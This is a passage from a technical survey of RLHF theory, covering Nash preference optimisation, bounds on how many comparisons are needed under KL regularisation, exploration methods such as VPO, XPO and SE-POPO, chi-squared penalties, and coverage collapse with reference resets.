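An extragradient method takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, and uses those win rates to take the real step from the original policy. The real step therefore accounts for the opponent's next move. Near the example's equilibrium, a plain update with step size 2 increases the distance from equilibrium by about 6% per round, while the extragradient version reduces it by about 5%. However, the trainer has to sample and compare responses twice per round. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) applies the method to language models and measures progress in the games with and without a penalty.

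Optimistic methods avoid the second set of comparisons by extrapolating from the last two rounds, using twice the latest win rates minus the previous ones. In the example, this reduces the distance by about 7% per round. Swamy and colleagues mention optimistic mirror descent as a way to make their method's final policy converge.

The reference policy can also move. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the penalised game around an arbitrary reference policy instead of always using the starting model. A proximal-point method solves such a game, makes the solution the new reference and repeats. With a penalty of 0.1 in the example, the first four solutions are about (0.60, 0.13, 0.28), (0.33, 0.21, 0.46), (0.27, 0.32, 0.40) and (0.30, 0.36, 0.34), approaching one third each. Finding each solution takes many ordinary updates. Moving the reference also removes the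 protection that a fixed one offers against errors in the preference model.

These calculations assume that the trainer knows every win rate, but the policy has to sample a response before anyone can compare it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for this reason, standard iterative methods can have regret that grows exponentially with $1/\beta$. If the factor were exactly $e^{1/\beta}$, halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise it from about 22,000 to 485 million. The paper's remedy is to make the policy deliberately try responses it would otherwise rarely produce. In one version, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but this version relies on additional oracles, which are subroutines that the theory assumes are available.

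### Do cyclic preferences matter in practice?

Psychologists have found cycles in individual people's choices since a 1969 study by Amos Tversky, but Munos and colleagues say that whether human preferences are really cyclic has long been debated. The language-model experiments provide only indirect evidence on this question.

Zhang and colleagues base their argument on accuracy, since Bradley–Terry reward models predict about 70% of comparisons correctly and preference models do clearly better. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) trains policies with SPPO and a related method, and reports higher AlpacaEval win rates when they use a general preference model instead of a Bradley–Terry one. But a preference model reads both responses together and can compare them in detail, which would help even if preferences contained no cycles.

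INPO's results suggest that its success comes mostly from features like its squared loss and its use of both the current policy and the starting model, and less from handling cycles. INPO beat iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval with a reward model as the judge, even though a reward model can't represent a cycle. Switching INPO to the preference model added another 5.0 points.

The choice of judge also limits what we can learn about people from these experiments. PairRM, other preference models and large language models supplied or judged the preferences, so any cycles may be model errors. *S-SPPO* (2026) still uses PairRM and about 60,000 prompts from the same dataset. In a direct test, people would compare three answers to the same prompt, two at a time. Each pair would need many judgments, because with only one per pair, random choices would produce an apparent cycle a quarter of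 the time.

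## How many comparisons are needed: guarantees under KL regularisation

Human comparisons are expensive, and theorists have proved bounds on how many a trainer needs to get a good policy. Most of these proofs use the Bradley–Terry model and the KL-penalised objective, with the starting model as a fixed reference. They usually also assume that the trainer can find that objective's exact optimum. The results therefore support the objective, and particular ways of choosing which responses people compare, more than they support any gradient rule.

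### What the theorems count

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines sample complexity as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. In RLHF, a sample is one human comparison, and the error is the gap $\varepsilon$ between the trained policy and the best one. Other theorems bound the regret, which can often be converted into a bound on sample complexity. If the total regret over $T$ comparisons is at most $c\sqrt{T}$, the average gap is at most $c/\sqrt{T}$, so at least one policy from the run has a gap that small. Then $c^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are enough to reach a gap of $\varepsilon$, and halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples that number.

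The size of the gap depends heavily on whether it includes the KL penalty. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the regularised optimum still gives the worst response 56% of the time. Its gap is zero with the KL penalty included, but 0.73 when only reward is counted.

To see what the assumption of exact optimisation hides, write $\hat r$ for the learned reward, $\hat J$ for the penalised objective that uses it, and $\hat\pi$ for the trained policy. For any other policy $\pi$,

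$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - \hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r] + \big(\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big).$$

The first term is the amount by which the reward model underrates $\pi$'s responses, and the second is the amount by which it overrates the trained policy's. Only the third measures how well the update rule optimised its objective, and it is never positive when the optimiser is exact. Suppose again that people find C as bad as A while the reward model gives C a reward of 1. With $\beta = 1$ and the true optimum as $\pi$, the terms are −0.043, 0.109 and −0.028, which sum to a gap of 0.038. The gap comes entirely from the second term, since the other two are negative. A trainer can reduce that term by collecting more comparisons or by scoring uncertain responses more cautiously.

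None of the guarantees below covers clipped updates. The convergence proofs for clipped PPO described earlier take the reward as given, so they don't show how many comparisons are needed. The proofs for Nash-MD and INPO cover update rules that use preferences, but they give convergence rates in rounds of exact updates, not comparisons.

### A bound for iterative RLHF

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, treat each response as a single decision and assume that its true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, where the weight vector has norm at most $B$. In each batch of training, the trainer fits the reward to all the comparisons so far and computes the KL-regularised optimum, which is the main policy. The trainer then chooses a second policy to explore, samples one response from each policy, and asks people which they prefer.

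The exploring policy should produce responses whose features differ from the main policy's in ways that earlier comparisons haven't covered. It may move away from the main policy only as long as $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them stays below a measure of this uncertainty, so that the information is worth the distance. Up to constants and logarithms, one of the main policies then comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, with the KL term included, after

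$$\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2 \varepsilon^2} \text{ comparisons}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{B} + e^{-B}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at a reward difference of $B$. The factor $1/\gamma^2$ rises from 26 at $B = 1$ to about 22,600 at $B = 5$. The number of batches grows only slightly faster than $d$, which suits developers who collect comparisons in weekly rounds.

The bound depends on the complexity of the reward, not on the size of the language model. Xiong and colleagues see this as an argument for training a separate reward model. With 4,096 features, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 43 billion comparisons, whereas Aouad and colleagues used at most 300,000 in their experiments. The bound is therefore more useful for showing which quantities matter than for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

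If existing data cover the responses of both the best policy and the starting model, the trainer can skip the exploring policy and take the second response from the starting model. Exploration is hard to carry out as the theorem describes, because nobody has a formula for a neural network's uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as taking the best of several samples or sampling at a different temperature. Their iterative version of DPO beat ordinary DPO when a large reward model, rather than people, compared the responses.

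### Why a policy may never find the best response

Online DPO repeatedly samples two responses from the current policy, obtains a judgement of which is better, and runs DPO again on all the comparisons so far. It explores only through the policy's own randomness. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail even with only two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a starting model from which, with at least some fixed probability, online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds for $\beta = 0.01$ and 36 billion for $\beta = 0.005$.

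The starting model in such a case rarely gives the best response. Suppose it does so once in 268,000 attempts. With $\beta = 0.01$, the KL penalty for always giving that response is only $0.01 \times \log 268{,}000 = 0.125$, so the best policy would use it all the time. The trainer will probably need over a hundred thousand samples to see the response once, and until then it cannot learn from comparisons that the response is good.

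The usual remedy in reinforcement learning theory is optimism. Among the reward functions that fit the data reasonably well, the trainer acts on one under which a policy can earn a high reward. If that function is right, the policy does well; otherwise, the policy tries the overrated responses and the next comparisons correct the error.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, build this into the fitting of the reward. Their method, VPO, minimises

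$$\ell(r) - \alpha \max_\pi J(r, \pi),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. Suppose people have compared only A and B. The data then leave C's reward open, and the second term pushes it up, so the next policy gives C more often and people get to judge it.

Adding ten to every reward would raise the second term without changing any prediction, so VPO requires the average reward over a fixed set of calibration responses to be zero. The maximum then equals $-\beta$ times the average of $\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses, where $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy for reward $r$. VPO thus becomes DPO with one extra term that lowers the probability of the calibration responses. If these responses come from the starting model, optimism pushes the policy away from what that model usually writes.

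In simulated problems with ten possible responses, VPO lost slightly more reward than a non-exploring method over the first 100 rounds but less in the long run. A programmed reward generated the comparisons.

### Where VPO's exponential factor comes from

If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$ and are linear in $d$ features, Cen and colleagues prove that VPO's regret, including the KL term, is at most about

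$$e^{2R + R/\beta}\,\sqrt{\kappa\, d\, T}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ is 1 when the calibration responses come from the starting model. For $R = 1$, the exponential is 20 when $\beta = 1$ and 163,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. The number of comparisons grows with the square of this exponential, which is 400 when $\beta = 1$ and 26 billion when $\beta = 0.1$.

The factor $e^{2R}$ reflects how little information people's choices give about the reward difference when one response is much better than the other. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 raises the win rate from 50% to 73%, which a few dozen comparisons can usually detect. Raising it from 8 to 9 only reduces the better response's losses from one comparison in 3,000 to one in 8,100. When the win rate is near 100%, a tiny error in estimating it can therefore mean a large error in the reward, and the proof has to cover this worst case.

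The factor $e^{R/\beta}$ arises instead because VPO uses calibration responses to fix the zero point of the reward. Its proof must therefore bound the reward model's error in comparing the current policy's responses with the calibration responses. But people only compare pairs from the current policy, which may rarely give some of the starting model's responses. The probabilities of those responses can be up to $e^{2R/\beta}$ times lower than under the starting model, and the square root of this factor appears in the regret bound.

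Xie and colleagues avoid the second factor by changing the pairs. Their method, XPO, takes one response from the current policy and one from the starting model, so people judge the comparison that the proof needs. XPO also adds a single term to DPO's loss, which lowers the probability of the starting model's sampled responses. Its gap after $T$ comparisons, again with the KL term, is at most about

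$$(V_{\max} + R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}} \log|\Pi|}{T}}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the range of the reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set $\Pi$, and $V_{\max}/\beta$ bounds the magnitude of any policy's log-ratio to the starting model. The set $\Pi$ must include the regularised optimum.

The coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well a single sampling distribution could cover the responses of every policy in the set. In the three-response example, sampling A, B and C equally often gives each response a third of the time, so coverability is at most 3. The starting model gives C once in 20 samples, and bounds for passive exploration depend on that factor of 20. For language models, coverability is small only if the policies in the set resemble one another. If the set is unrestricted, coverability can be as large as the number of possible responses.

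XPO's theorem also assumes that the trainer finds the true minimum of the modified loss. The extra term makes this loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimum will be harder to find as $\beta$ shrinks. In their preliminary experiments, XPO performed as well as other versions of DPO while using considerably less preference data.

### Choosing a better opponent

XPO still has a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$ in its gap. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, show that the Bradley–Terry model does not make this exponential dependence on the reward range unavoidable, although Xie and colleagues had considered it intrinsic to the model. (The first author is not the Chen of the monograph on reinforcement learning.) Chen, Chen and colleagues attribute the dependence to the source of the second response in each pair.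 If that response comes from the starting model, the improved policy soon wins nearly every comparison, and people's answers no longer distinguish a good response from an excellent one.

Their method, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent from time to time:

1. Start with the starting model as the opponent.
2. Train a policy to win as often as possible against this opponent, with an optimism term that favours high win rates instead of high rewards.
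3. Make the resulting policy the new opponent and repeat, for about $R_{\max}$ stages.

People's choices measure win rates, so learning to win against a fixed opponent doesn't involve the exponential factor. If the best policy is far better than the opponent, it wins almost always. A policy with nearly the same win rate must also win well over half the time, so its reward exceeds the opponent's by at least a constant. After enough stages, the opponent is close to the best policy, and comparisons with near-certain outcomes are no longer a problem. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, its remaining gap in reward is at most $20 R_{\max}$ times its remaining gap in win rate.

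SE-POPO needs about $d\, R_{\max}^7 \log|\mathcal{R}| / \varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration. The table compares the factors that depend on the reward range, leaving out the smaller factor $(V_{\max} + R_{\max})^2$ in XPO's bound:

| Reward range | Win rate of the best response over the worst | XPO, $e^{4R_{\max}}$ | SE-POPO, $R_{\max}^7$ |
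|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 2,981 | 128 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 490 million | 78,125 |
| 10 | 99.995% | $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 10 million |

InstructGPT's labellers agreed only 73% of the time, so the exponential factor may be small for everyday chat. It matters for questions with one correct answer, which nearly everyone prefers.

The two theorems bound different quantities. SE-POPO's gap counts only reward, not the KL term. Its theorem requires $\beta$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$ and the best policy's KL divergence from the starting model to be bounded. The main proof also assumes that win rates are linear in known features.

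Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds on chat prompts, with a learned preference model supplying the comparisons. That model also judged the held-out prompts:

| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 36.1% | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2% | 2,346 |
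| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1% | 2,358 |

The order agrees with the theory, but the differences on held-out prompts are under one percentage point. Exploration also seems to lengthen answers. Chen and colleagues point out that the extra terms in XPO and SE-POPO reward the policy for making earlier responses less likely, which it can do by writing longer ones. Another test used iterative DPO and changed only the source of the second response. After three rounds, taking both responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 91.2% over the base model, against 89.4% when the second came from the starting model.

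### The case for not exploring

Most RLHF systems optimise the current reward estimate without deliberate exploration, an approach theorists call greedy learning. Kang (2026) reports in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that Wu and colleagues (not the Wu of SPPO) proved in 2025 that greedy learning has a total regret of order $\log T$, with the KL term included. The bounds for VPO and XPO correspond to a total regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, so greedy learning has the better rate.

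KL regularisation keeps the policy random. If rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, the regularised policy produces every response at least $e^{-2B/\beta}$ times as often as the starting model does, so people continue to see all of them.

Second, a small error in the reward has very little effect on the policy's gap, which equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ and grows roughly with the square of the error. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, overrating C by 0.2 gives a gap of 0.0022, and overrating it by 0.1 gives a gap of 0.0005. The squared error of a fitted reward typically shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ comparisons. The gap therefore shrinks at the same rate, and adding up $1/t$ over $T$ rounds gives about $\log T$.

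Xie and colleagues' negative result is compatible with the logarithmic rate, which holds for fixed $\beta$ as $T$ grows and omits constants that depend on $\beta$. In the two-response case with $\beta = 0.01$, online DPO can lose at least 1/8 in each of 134,000 rounds, or about 16,800 in total, before the logarithmic rate begins to help. Greedy learning is therefore reasonable when the penalty is moderate and the starting model sometimes gives good responses, but exploration becomes more attractive when the penalty is weak and good responses are rare.

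Kang goes further and proves that the total regret of greedy learning stays below a fixed limit no matter how long training lasts. With a fixed dataset sampled from the starting model, the number of comparisons needed grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

These rates are for an easier task, because Kang measures only whether the reward model ranks the best response first. The measure leaves out the KL term and the rest of the policy's distribution. If the reward model in the example is exactly right, this regret is zero, even though the policy with $\beta = 1$ gives C only 11% of the time. The result is relevant to a developer who uses the reward model to pick among sampled answers, but it doesn't cover the quality of the responses that people see while giving feedback.

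The proof also requires almost every prompt to have a single best response, with a reward that exceeds all the others by at least a fixed margin. This must hold for every reward function the trainer considers, and the true reward must be one of them. Once the error in the estimated reward is small enough relative to the margin, the estimate ranks the correct response first, and the remaining error doesn't change that choice. The margin assumption doesn't fit open-ended prompts well, because they often have several almost equally good answers.

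### When the dataset is fixed

With no new comparisons, optimism is dangerous because nobody will correct an overrated response. The standard approach is pessimism, which subtracts the uncertainty from each estimated reward. If the estimate is 1 ± 0.8 for C and 0.5 ± 0.1 for B, the pessimistic score is 0.2 for C and 0.4 for B, so the policy favours B.

Xiong and colleagues prove that the gap between the trained policy and any given policy then depends on how well the dataset covers the given policy's responses, so the dataset doesn't need to cover every possible response. One version penalises the policy's overall uncertainty relative to a chosen reference policy. This version also guarantees that, with high probability, the trained policy is no worse than that reference, however poor the coverage.

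Reversing the sign of VPO's extra term makes the method pessimistic, because the fit then favours reward functions under which even the best policy does badly. Training then pulls the policy towards the calibration responses. Given sufficient coverage, the gap shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, and the trainer does not have to estimate uncertainty explicitly.

An ordinary KL penalty also discourages unfamiliar responses, but Huang and others argued in 2024 that it is too weak to prevent over-optimisation. Suppose the starting model gives a bad response once in a million attempts. The response's true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 1, while all other responses correctly get 0.5. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons has an 82% chance of not including the bad response, so the error can go unnoticed. With $\beta = 0.025$, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies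 the bad response's odds by $e^{20}$, so the policy gives it 99.8% of the time.

If the KL penalty is replaced with $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, which is almost the same for small changes, its probability rises only 21-fold, to about one in 48,000. The rise is smaller because the chi-squared penalty grows much faster with the probability ratio.

The chi-squared divergence also matches the reward model's uncertainty. Let $e$ be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward over the starting model's responses, after a constant shift that makes the errors average zero. For any policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

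$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - r]\big| \;\le\; e\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}.$$

A trainer who penalises the chi-squared divergence therefore penalises the largest error the reward model could be making. With the best penalty strength for a comparison policy $\pi$, the trained policy's expected reward is at most $2e\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$ below that of $\pi$. For always answering C, the divergence is 19, so with $e = 0.05$ the gap is at most 0.44. No similar bound holds for the KL penalty. In the one-in-a-million example, the reward model's error of 1 on that response ruins the policy even though it contributes only 0.001 to $e$.

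Chi-squared preference optimisation applies this idea to DPO by using both penalties. With $\rho$ for the ratio of a response's probability to its probability under the starting model, the optimum of the combined objective satisfies

$$r = \beta\,(\log \rho + \rho) + \text{constant}.$$

The method therefore replaces DPO's log-ratio with $\log\rho + \rho$. The logarithm keeps every probability positive, and the extra $\rho$ restrains responses that have become much more common.

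When the reward model wrongly gives C a score of 1, the combined penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ gives probabilities of about (0.10, 0.58, 0.32) and a true reward of 0.29, compared with 0.016 for the KL penalty alone. No strength of the KL penalty alone does as well in this example. If C really is the best response, the combined penalty reduces the expected reward from 0.98 to 0.61. The loss also contains the ratio itself, which can be very large for long responses. The earlier 500-token response, with a log-ratio of about 5, would contribute roughly 150 rather than about 5.

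## When KL regularisation fails: coverage collapse and reference resets

Most bounds on the number of human comparisons assume the trainer can find the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* drops that assumption and counts gradient steps as well as responses. It proves that gradient ascent can need exponentially many steps to get close to the best reward, even when the starting model gives a best response one time in six. During such runs, the expected reward keeps rising while the best response becomes extremely rare, which the paper calls coverage collapse. Its remedy is a strong KL penalty towards a reference policy that the trainer repeatedly replaces with the latest policy.

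### Coverage and best-of-N sampling

Coverage is the average number of attempts a policy needs to produce a best response, so smaller values are better. The simplest way to use good coverage is best-of-$N$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ responses without any training. If a best response has probability $p$, all $N$ samples miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. Averaged over prompts, this probability is at most the coverage divided by $N$. In the three-response example, the starting model has a coverage of 20, so 60 samples miss C less than 5% of the time.

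Best-of-$N$ has to repeat this sampling for every answer. Training should need it only once, and ideally the amount needed should still depend on how good the starting model is. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* calls an algorithm coverage-preserving if the numbers of responses and gradient steps it needs are both at most polynomial in the starting model's coverage, the complexity of the policy class and the inverse of the permitted error. This is hard to achieve because a policy in training samples from itself rather than from the starting model, as best-of-$N$ does. If the policy's coverage gets worse, it stops producing the responses it needs to learn from.

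### How the best response disappears

The lower bound uses a single prompt and a permitted error $\varepsilon$ of at most 1/64. The starting model gives the best response, with reward 1, one sixth of the time. It gives a second response, with reward $1 - 3\varepsilon$, one third of the time. It spreads the remaining half of its probability equally over at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad responses, all with reward 0. The coverage is 6, and 26 samples would include the best response 99% of the time.

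The policy has a separate parameter for each response and the trainer computes every gradient exactly, so neither sampling noise nor shared weights can cause problems. Each parameter's gradient is the response's probability times its advantage. The two good responses have almost the same advantage, but the second-best is twice as probable as the best, so its parameter rises about twice as fast. Each bad response is so improbable that its parameter hardly falls. The bad responses lose probability mainly because the second-best response's growing weight increases the normaliser, which also reduces the best response's probability.

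Some algebra shows how far this goes. Let $p$, $q$ and $b$ be the probabilities of the best response, the second-best response and all the bad ones together. When $\varepsilon$ and the step size are very small, $b/p$ and $b/q$ both fall at the rate $b^2$, so the difference between them never changes:

$$\frac{b}{p} - \frac{b}{q} = 3 - 1.5 = 1.5.$$

As the bad responses disappear, $b/q$ goes to zero, so $p$ approaches two thirds of $b$. The best response disappears along with the bad ones:

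| Bad responses | Second-best | Best | Expected reward | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 0.50 | 6 |
| 25% | 61.9% | 13.1% | 0.75 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 83.8% | 6.2% | 0.90 | 16 |
| 1% | 98.3% | 0.66% | 0.99 | 151 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.07% | 0.999 | 1,501 |

A trainer watching the expected reward would see nothing wrong. The exact multiplicative update avoids the problem because it scales each response's probability according to its reward alone, so the best response never loses probability, even if it is rare. The failure therefore comes from the path gradient ascent takes, and it can occur even when the objective's optimum is good.

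### Why the penalty acts too late

A KL penalty towards the starting model may not prevent this, even though the starting model gives the best response often enough, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. A policy that close must give the best response at least two thirds of the time, which makes it at least twice as likely as the second-best. It starts out half as likely, so its odds against the second-best must at least quadruple. The penalised optimum multiplies these odds by $e^{3\varepsilon/\beta}$, so $\beta$ can be at most $3\varepsilon/\log 4$, or about $2.2\varepsilon$.

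Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and the policy has reached the last row of the table. Even with the strongest penalty allowed, the best response's penalised reward is only about 0.017 higher than the second-best's, and 0.014 of that comes from the penalty. The gradient multiplies this difference by the best response's probability, 0.0007, so a step of size 0.2 raises its parameter by about 0.000002. As a response becomes less probable, the penalty's pull towards it grows only logarithmically, while the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability.

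The theorem makes this precise. Suppose that the policy stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward from step $T$ onwards. Then, for any step size $\alpha$ up to 0.2 and any penalty strength,

$$T \;\ge\; \frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}},$$

and at some earlier step the coverage was worse than $\tfrac17 e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the bound is about one step for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 680 steps for 0.001 and 57 billion for 0.0001. Without any penalty, a separate bound already gives about $4 \times 10^{25}$ steps for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. These are lower bounds, so comparing them proves nothing about the true times, but it does suggest that a weak penalty is better than none.

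### How much the lower bound matters

While the policy in this construction is stuck on the second-best response, its reward is only about $3\varepsilon$ below the maximum. The 57 billion steps raise the reward from about 0.9997 to 0.9999, and few developers would train that long for so small a gain.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* also simulates a version with a larger gap. The second-best response has a reward of 0.8, the starting model gives the best response one time in 16, and there are 100 bad responses. With exact gradients and a weak fixed penalty ($\beta = 0.042$), REINFORCE first reached an expected reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps. With a strong penalty ($\beta = 1.28$), it took 2,911 steps when the reference was reset every 100 steps and 520 when it was reset every 10. Resets clearly help here, but they reduce the number of steps by a factor of 2.5 to 14, which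 is far less than an exponential improvement.

Collapse also requires graded rewards. If a checker gives only 0 or 1, the expected reward on a prompt is the probability of a best response, so the two can't move in opposite directions. Coverage can then get worse only if prompts share the policy's weights and progress on one prompt harms another. The theorem is therefore more relevant to learned reward models, which score responses on a continuous scale, than to most training on maths. This also helps explain why DAPO and CISPO could do well on checkable rewards without a KL penalty.

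Collapse isn't guaranteed even with graded rewards. In the three-response example, five exact gradient steps raise C's probability from 0.05 to 0.08. C gains probability because the only bad response is a common one, so its parameter falls quickly, and because C's reward is well above B's.

### Resetting the reference

The general scheme is approximate policy mirror descent (APMD). Each round has two steps:

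1. Make the latest policy $\pi_t$ the reference.
2. Train towards the policy that maximises expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$, and stop when the result is close enough.

The target in each round is the exact multiplicative update with step size $\eta = 1/\beta$. Because the updates accumulate over rounds, a single round doesn't have to reach the best policy, and $\beta$ can be about as large as the largest reward instead of a small multiple of $\varepsilon$. This keeps the target close to the reference, so the policy can reach it before coverage deteriorates.

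"Close enough" has an exact meaning. If $C_0$ is the starting model's coverage and there are $T$ rounds, the KL divergence from the trained policy to each round's target must satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t^\star) \;\le\; \frac{1}{64\, C_0\, T^2 \log(eT)}, \qquad \pi_t^\star \propto \pi_t\, e^{\eta r}.$$

The final policy's expected reward is then at most $\log(2C_0)/(\eta T)$ below the maximum. The bound for exact updates is the same without the factor of 2 inside the logarithm.

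The proof tracks the total probability of the best responses. An exact round never lowers this probability, and an inexact round lowers its square root by at most the square root of the KL error, because the KL divergence is at least as large as the squared distance between the square roots of the two sets of probabilities. For a single prompt, the tolerance keeps the total decrease in this square root over all $T$ rounds below one eighth of its starting value. The best responses therefore always keep at least $(7/8)^2$, or about 77%, of their starting probability. With many prompts, the errors may be concentrated on a few of them, so the theorem guarantees only that, on most prompts, every policy in the run gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model does.

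The convergence rate then follows much as it does for exact updates, from the limit on how far this probability can grow.

The tolerance is very strict. For a coverage of 20, $\eta = 1$ and a permitted error of 0.1, the theorem requires 37 rounds, each with a KL error of at most 0.00000012. By comparison, the first round in the three-response example moves the policy by a KL divergence of 0.052.

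### What each algorithm costs

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* analyses simplified versions of familiar methods to count the responses and gradient steps this scheme needs. PPO-NoClip maximises the ratio-weighted reward minus the KL penalty and takes several gradient steps on each batch. PPO-Lite adds PPO's clipping to the reward term. The squared-loss methods are the Kimi loss, with either the mean reward or an estimated normaliser, and a version of REBEL that samples both responses from the latest policy.

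In the table, $d$ is the number of features, $B$ is a bound on the size of the reward, and $\lvert\Pi\rvert$ is the number of candidate policies. The table leaves out constants and logarithms of the other quantities:

| Algorithm | Penalty strength $\beta$ | Gradient steps | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | $B$ | $C_0 B^3/\varepsilon^3$ | $C_0 B^3 d/\varepsilon^3$ |
| PPO-Lite | $B$ | no general bound | $C_0 B^3 \log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon^3$ |
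| Kimi loss, mean reward | $C_0^{1/4} B^{3/2}/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | $C_0^{5/4} B^{7/2}/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ | $C_0^{5/4} B^{7/2} d/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ |
| Kimi loss, estimated normaliser | $B$ | $C_0 B^3/\varepsilon^3$ | $C_0^{3/2} B^4 d/\varepsilon^4$ |
| REBEL, on-policy | $2B/\log(2C_0)$ | $C_0 B^3/\varepsilon^3$ | $C_0 B^3/\varepsilon^3$ |

Halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of responses that PPO-NoClip and REBEL need by 8. For the Kimi loss with the mean reward, the factor is 11, because the minimum of the loss isn't quite the exact update. The loss equals the squared error from the exact update's log-ratios plus $\beta^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi)^2$, and this extra term pulls the policy back towards the old one. Smaller rounds reduce the bias, but more of them are needed. Estimating the normaliser instead allows larger rounds, but the number of extra responses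 needed per prompt grows with $1/\varepsilon$, so halving the error multiplies the total number of responses by 16.

REBEL has no such bias. With fixed features, its loss on every batch is a convex quadratic function of the weights, and the exact update fits it perfectly. Adding features therefore hardly raises the number of responses it needs. REBEL's original analysis had to assume that the source of the second response covered good responses well enough. Here the latest policy supplies both responses, and the theorem shows that its coverage remains good.

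These are all upper bounds, so they don't show that REBEL would beat the Kimi loss in practice. They are also extremely loose. The explicit bound on a round of PPO-NoClip contains the constant $190e^9$, about 1.5 million. With a coverage of 20, $B = 1$ and an error of 0.1, it comes to over ten trillion gradient steps per round. In the three-response example, the first round comes within the tolerance after about 45 exact steps of size 1.

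The paper contrasts these methods with A\*-PO and online DPO, which sample new responses but keep the starting model as the reference. It argues that a squared-loss version of online DPO is prone to coverage collapse because it has the same optimum as the fixed-penalty objective. That is plausible, but the lower bound doesn't establish it, because the bound applies to the path of gradient ascent on expected reward, and training on a regression loss with the same optimum can follow a different path.

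### What clipping adds

PPO introduced clipping as a replacement for a KL penalty, but in this theory the two serve different purposes. The penalty determines each round's target and keeps it close to the reference, which makes the optimisation easier. Clipping limits how much one sampled response can count, which reduces the number of responses required for a reliable estimate.

If a candidate policy gives C half the time, each sampled C counts tenfold without clipping, and the batch must be large enough to average out the resulting noise. With an upper limit of 2.72, a sampled C adds at most 2.72 times its reward. The batch size in PPO-Lite's guarantee therefore depends on the clipping limits, not on the ratios the policy reaches during training. PPO-NoClip has no clipping limits, so its proof relies on the strong penalty and fixed features to keep the ratios bounded.

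The clipping limits must also be wide enough to include the target's ratios. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, these ratios lie between $e^{-2R/\beta}$ and $e^{2R/\beta}$, which is the interval PPO-Lite uses. A tighter clip could remove the incentive to reach the target, and a looser one lets in more noise. For rewards from −0.5 to 0.5, the interval is 0.37 to 2.72 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.82 to 1.22 with $\beta = 5$. The clip should therefore be tighter when the penalty is stronger.

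On that scale, PPO's usual interval of 0.8 to 1.2 suits a $\beta$ of about 5. With $\beta = 1$, it would be too narrow for the three-response example, where the first target raises C's probability by a factor of 2.18. These numbers don't transfer directly to real systems, because PPO clips individual tokens, while the theorem is about clipping whole responses.

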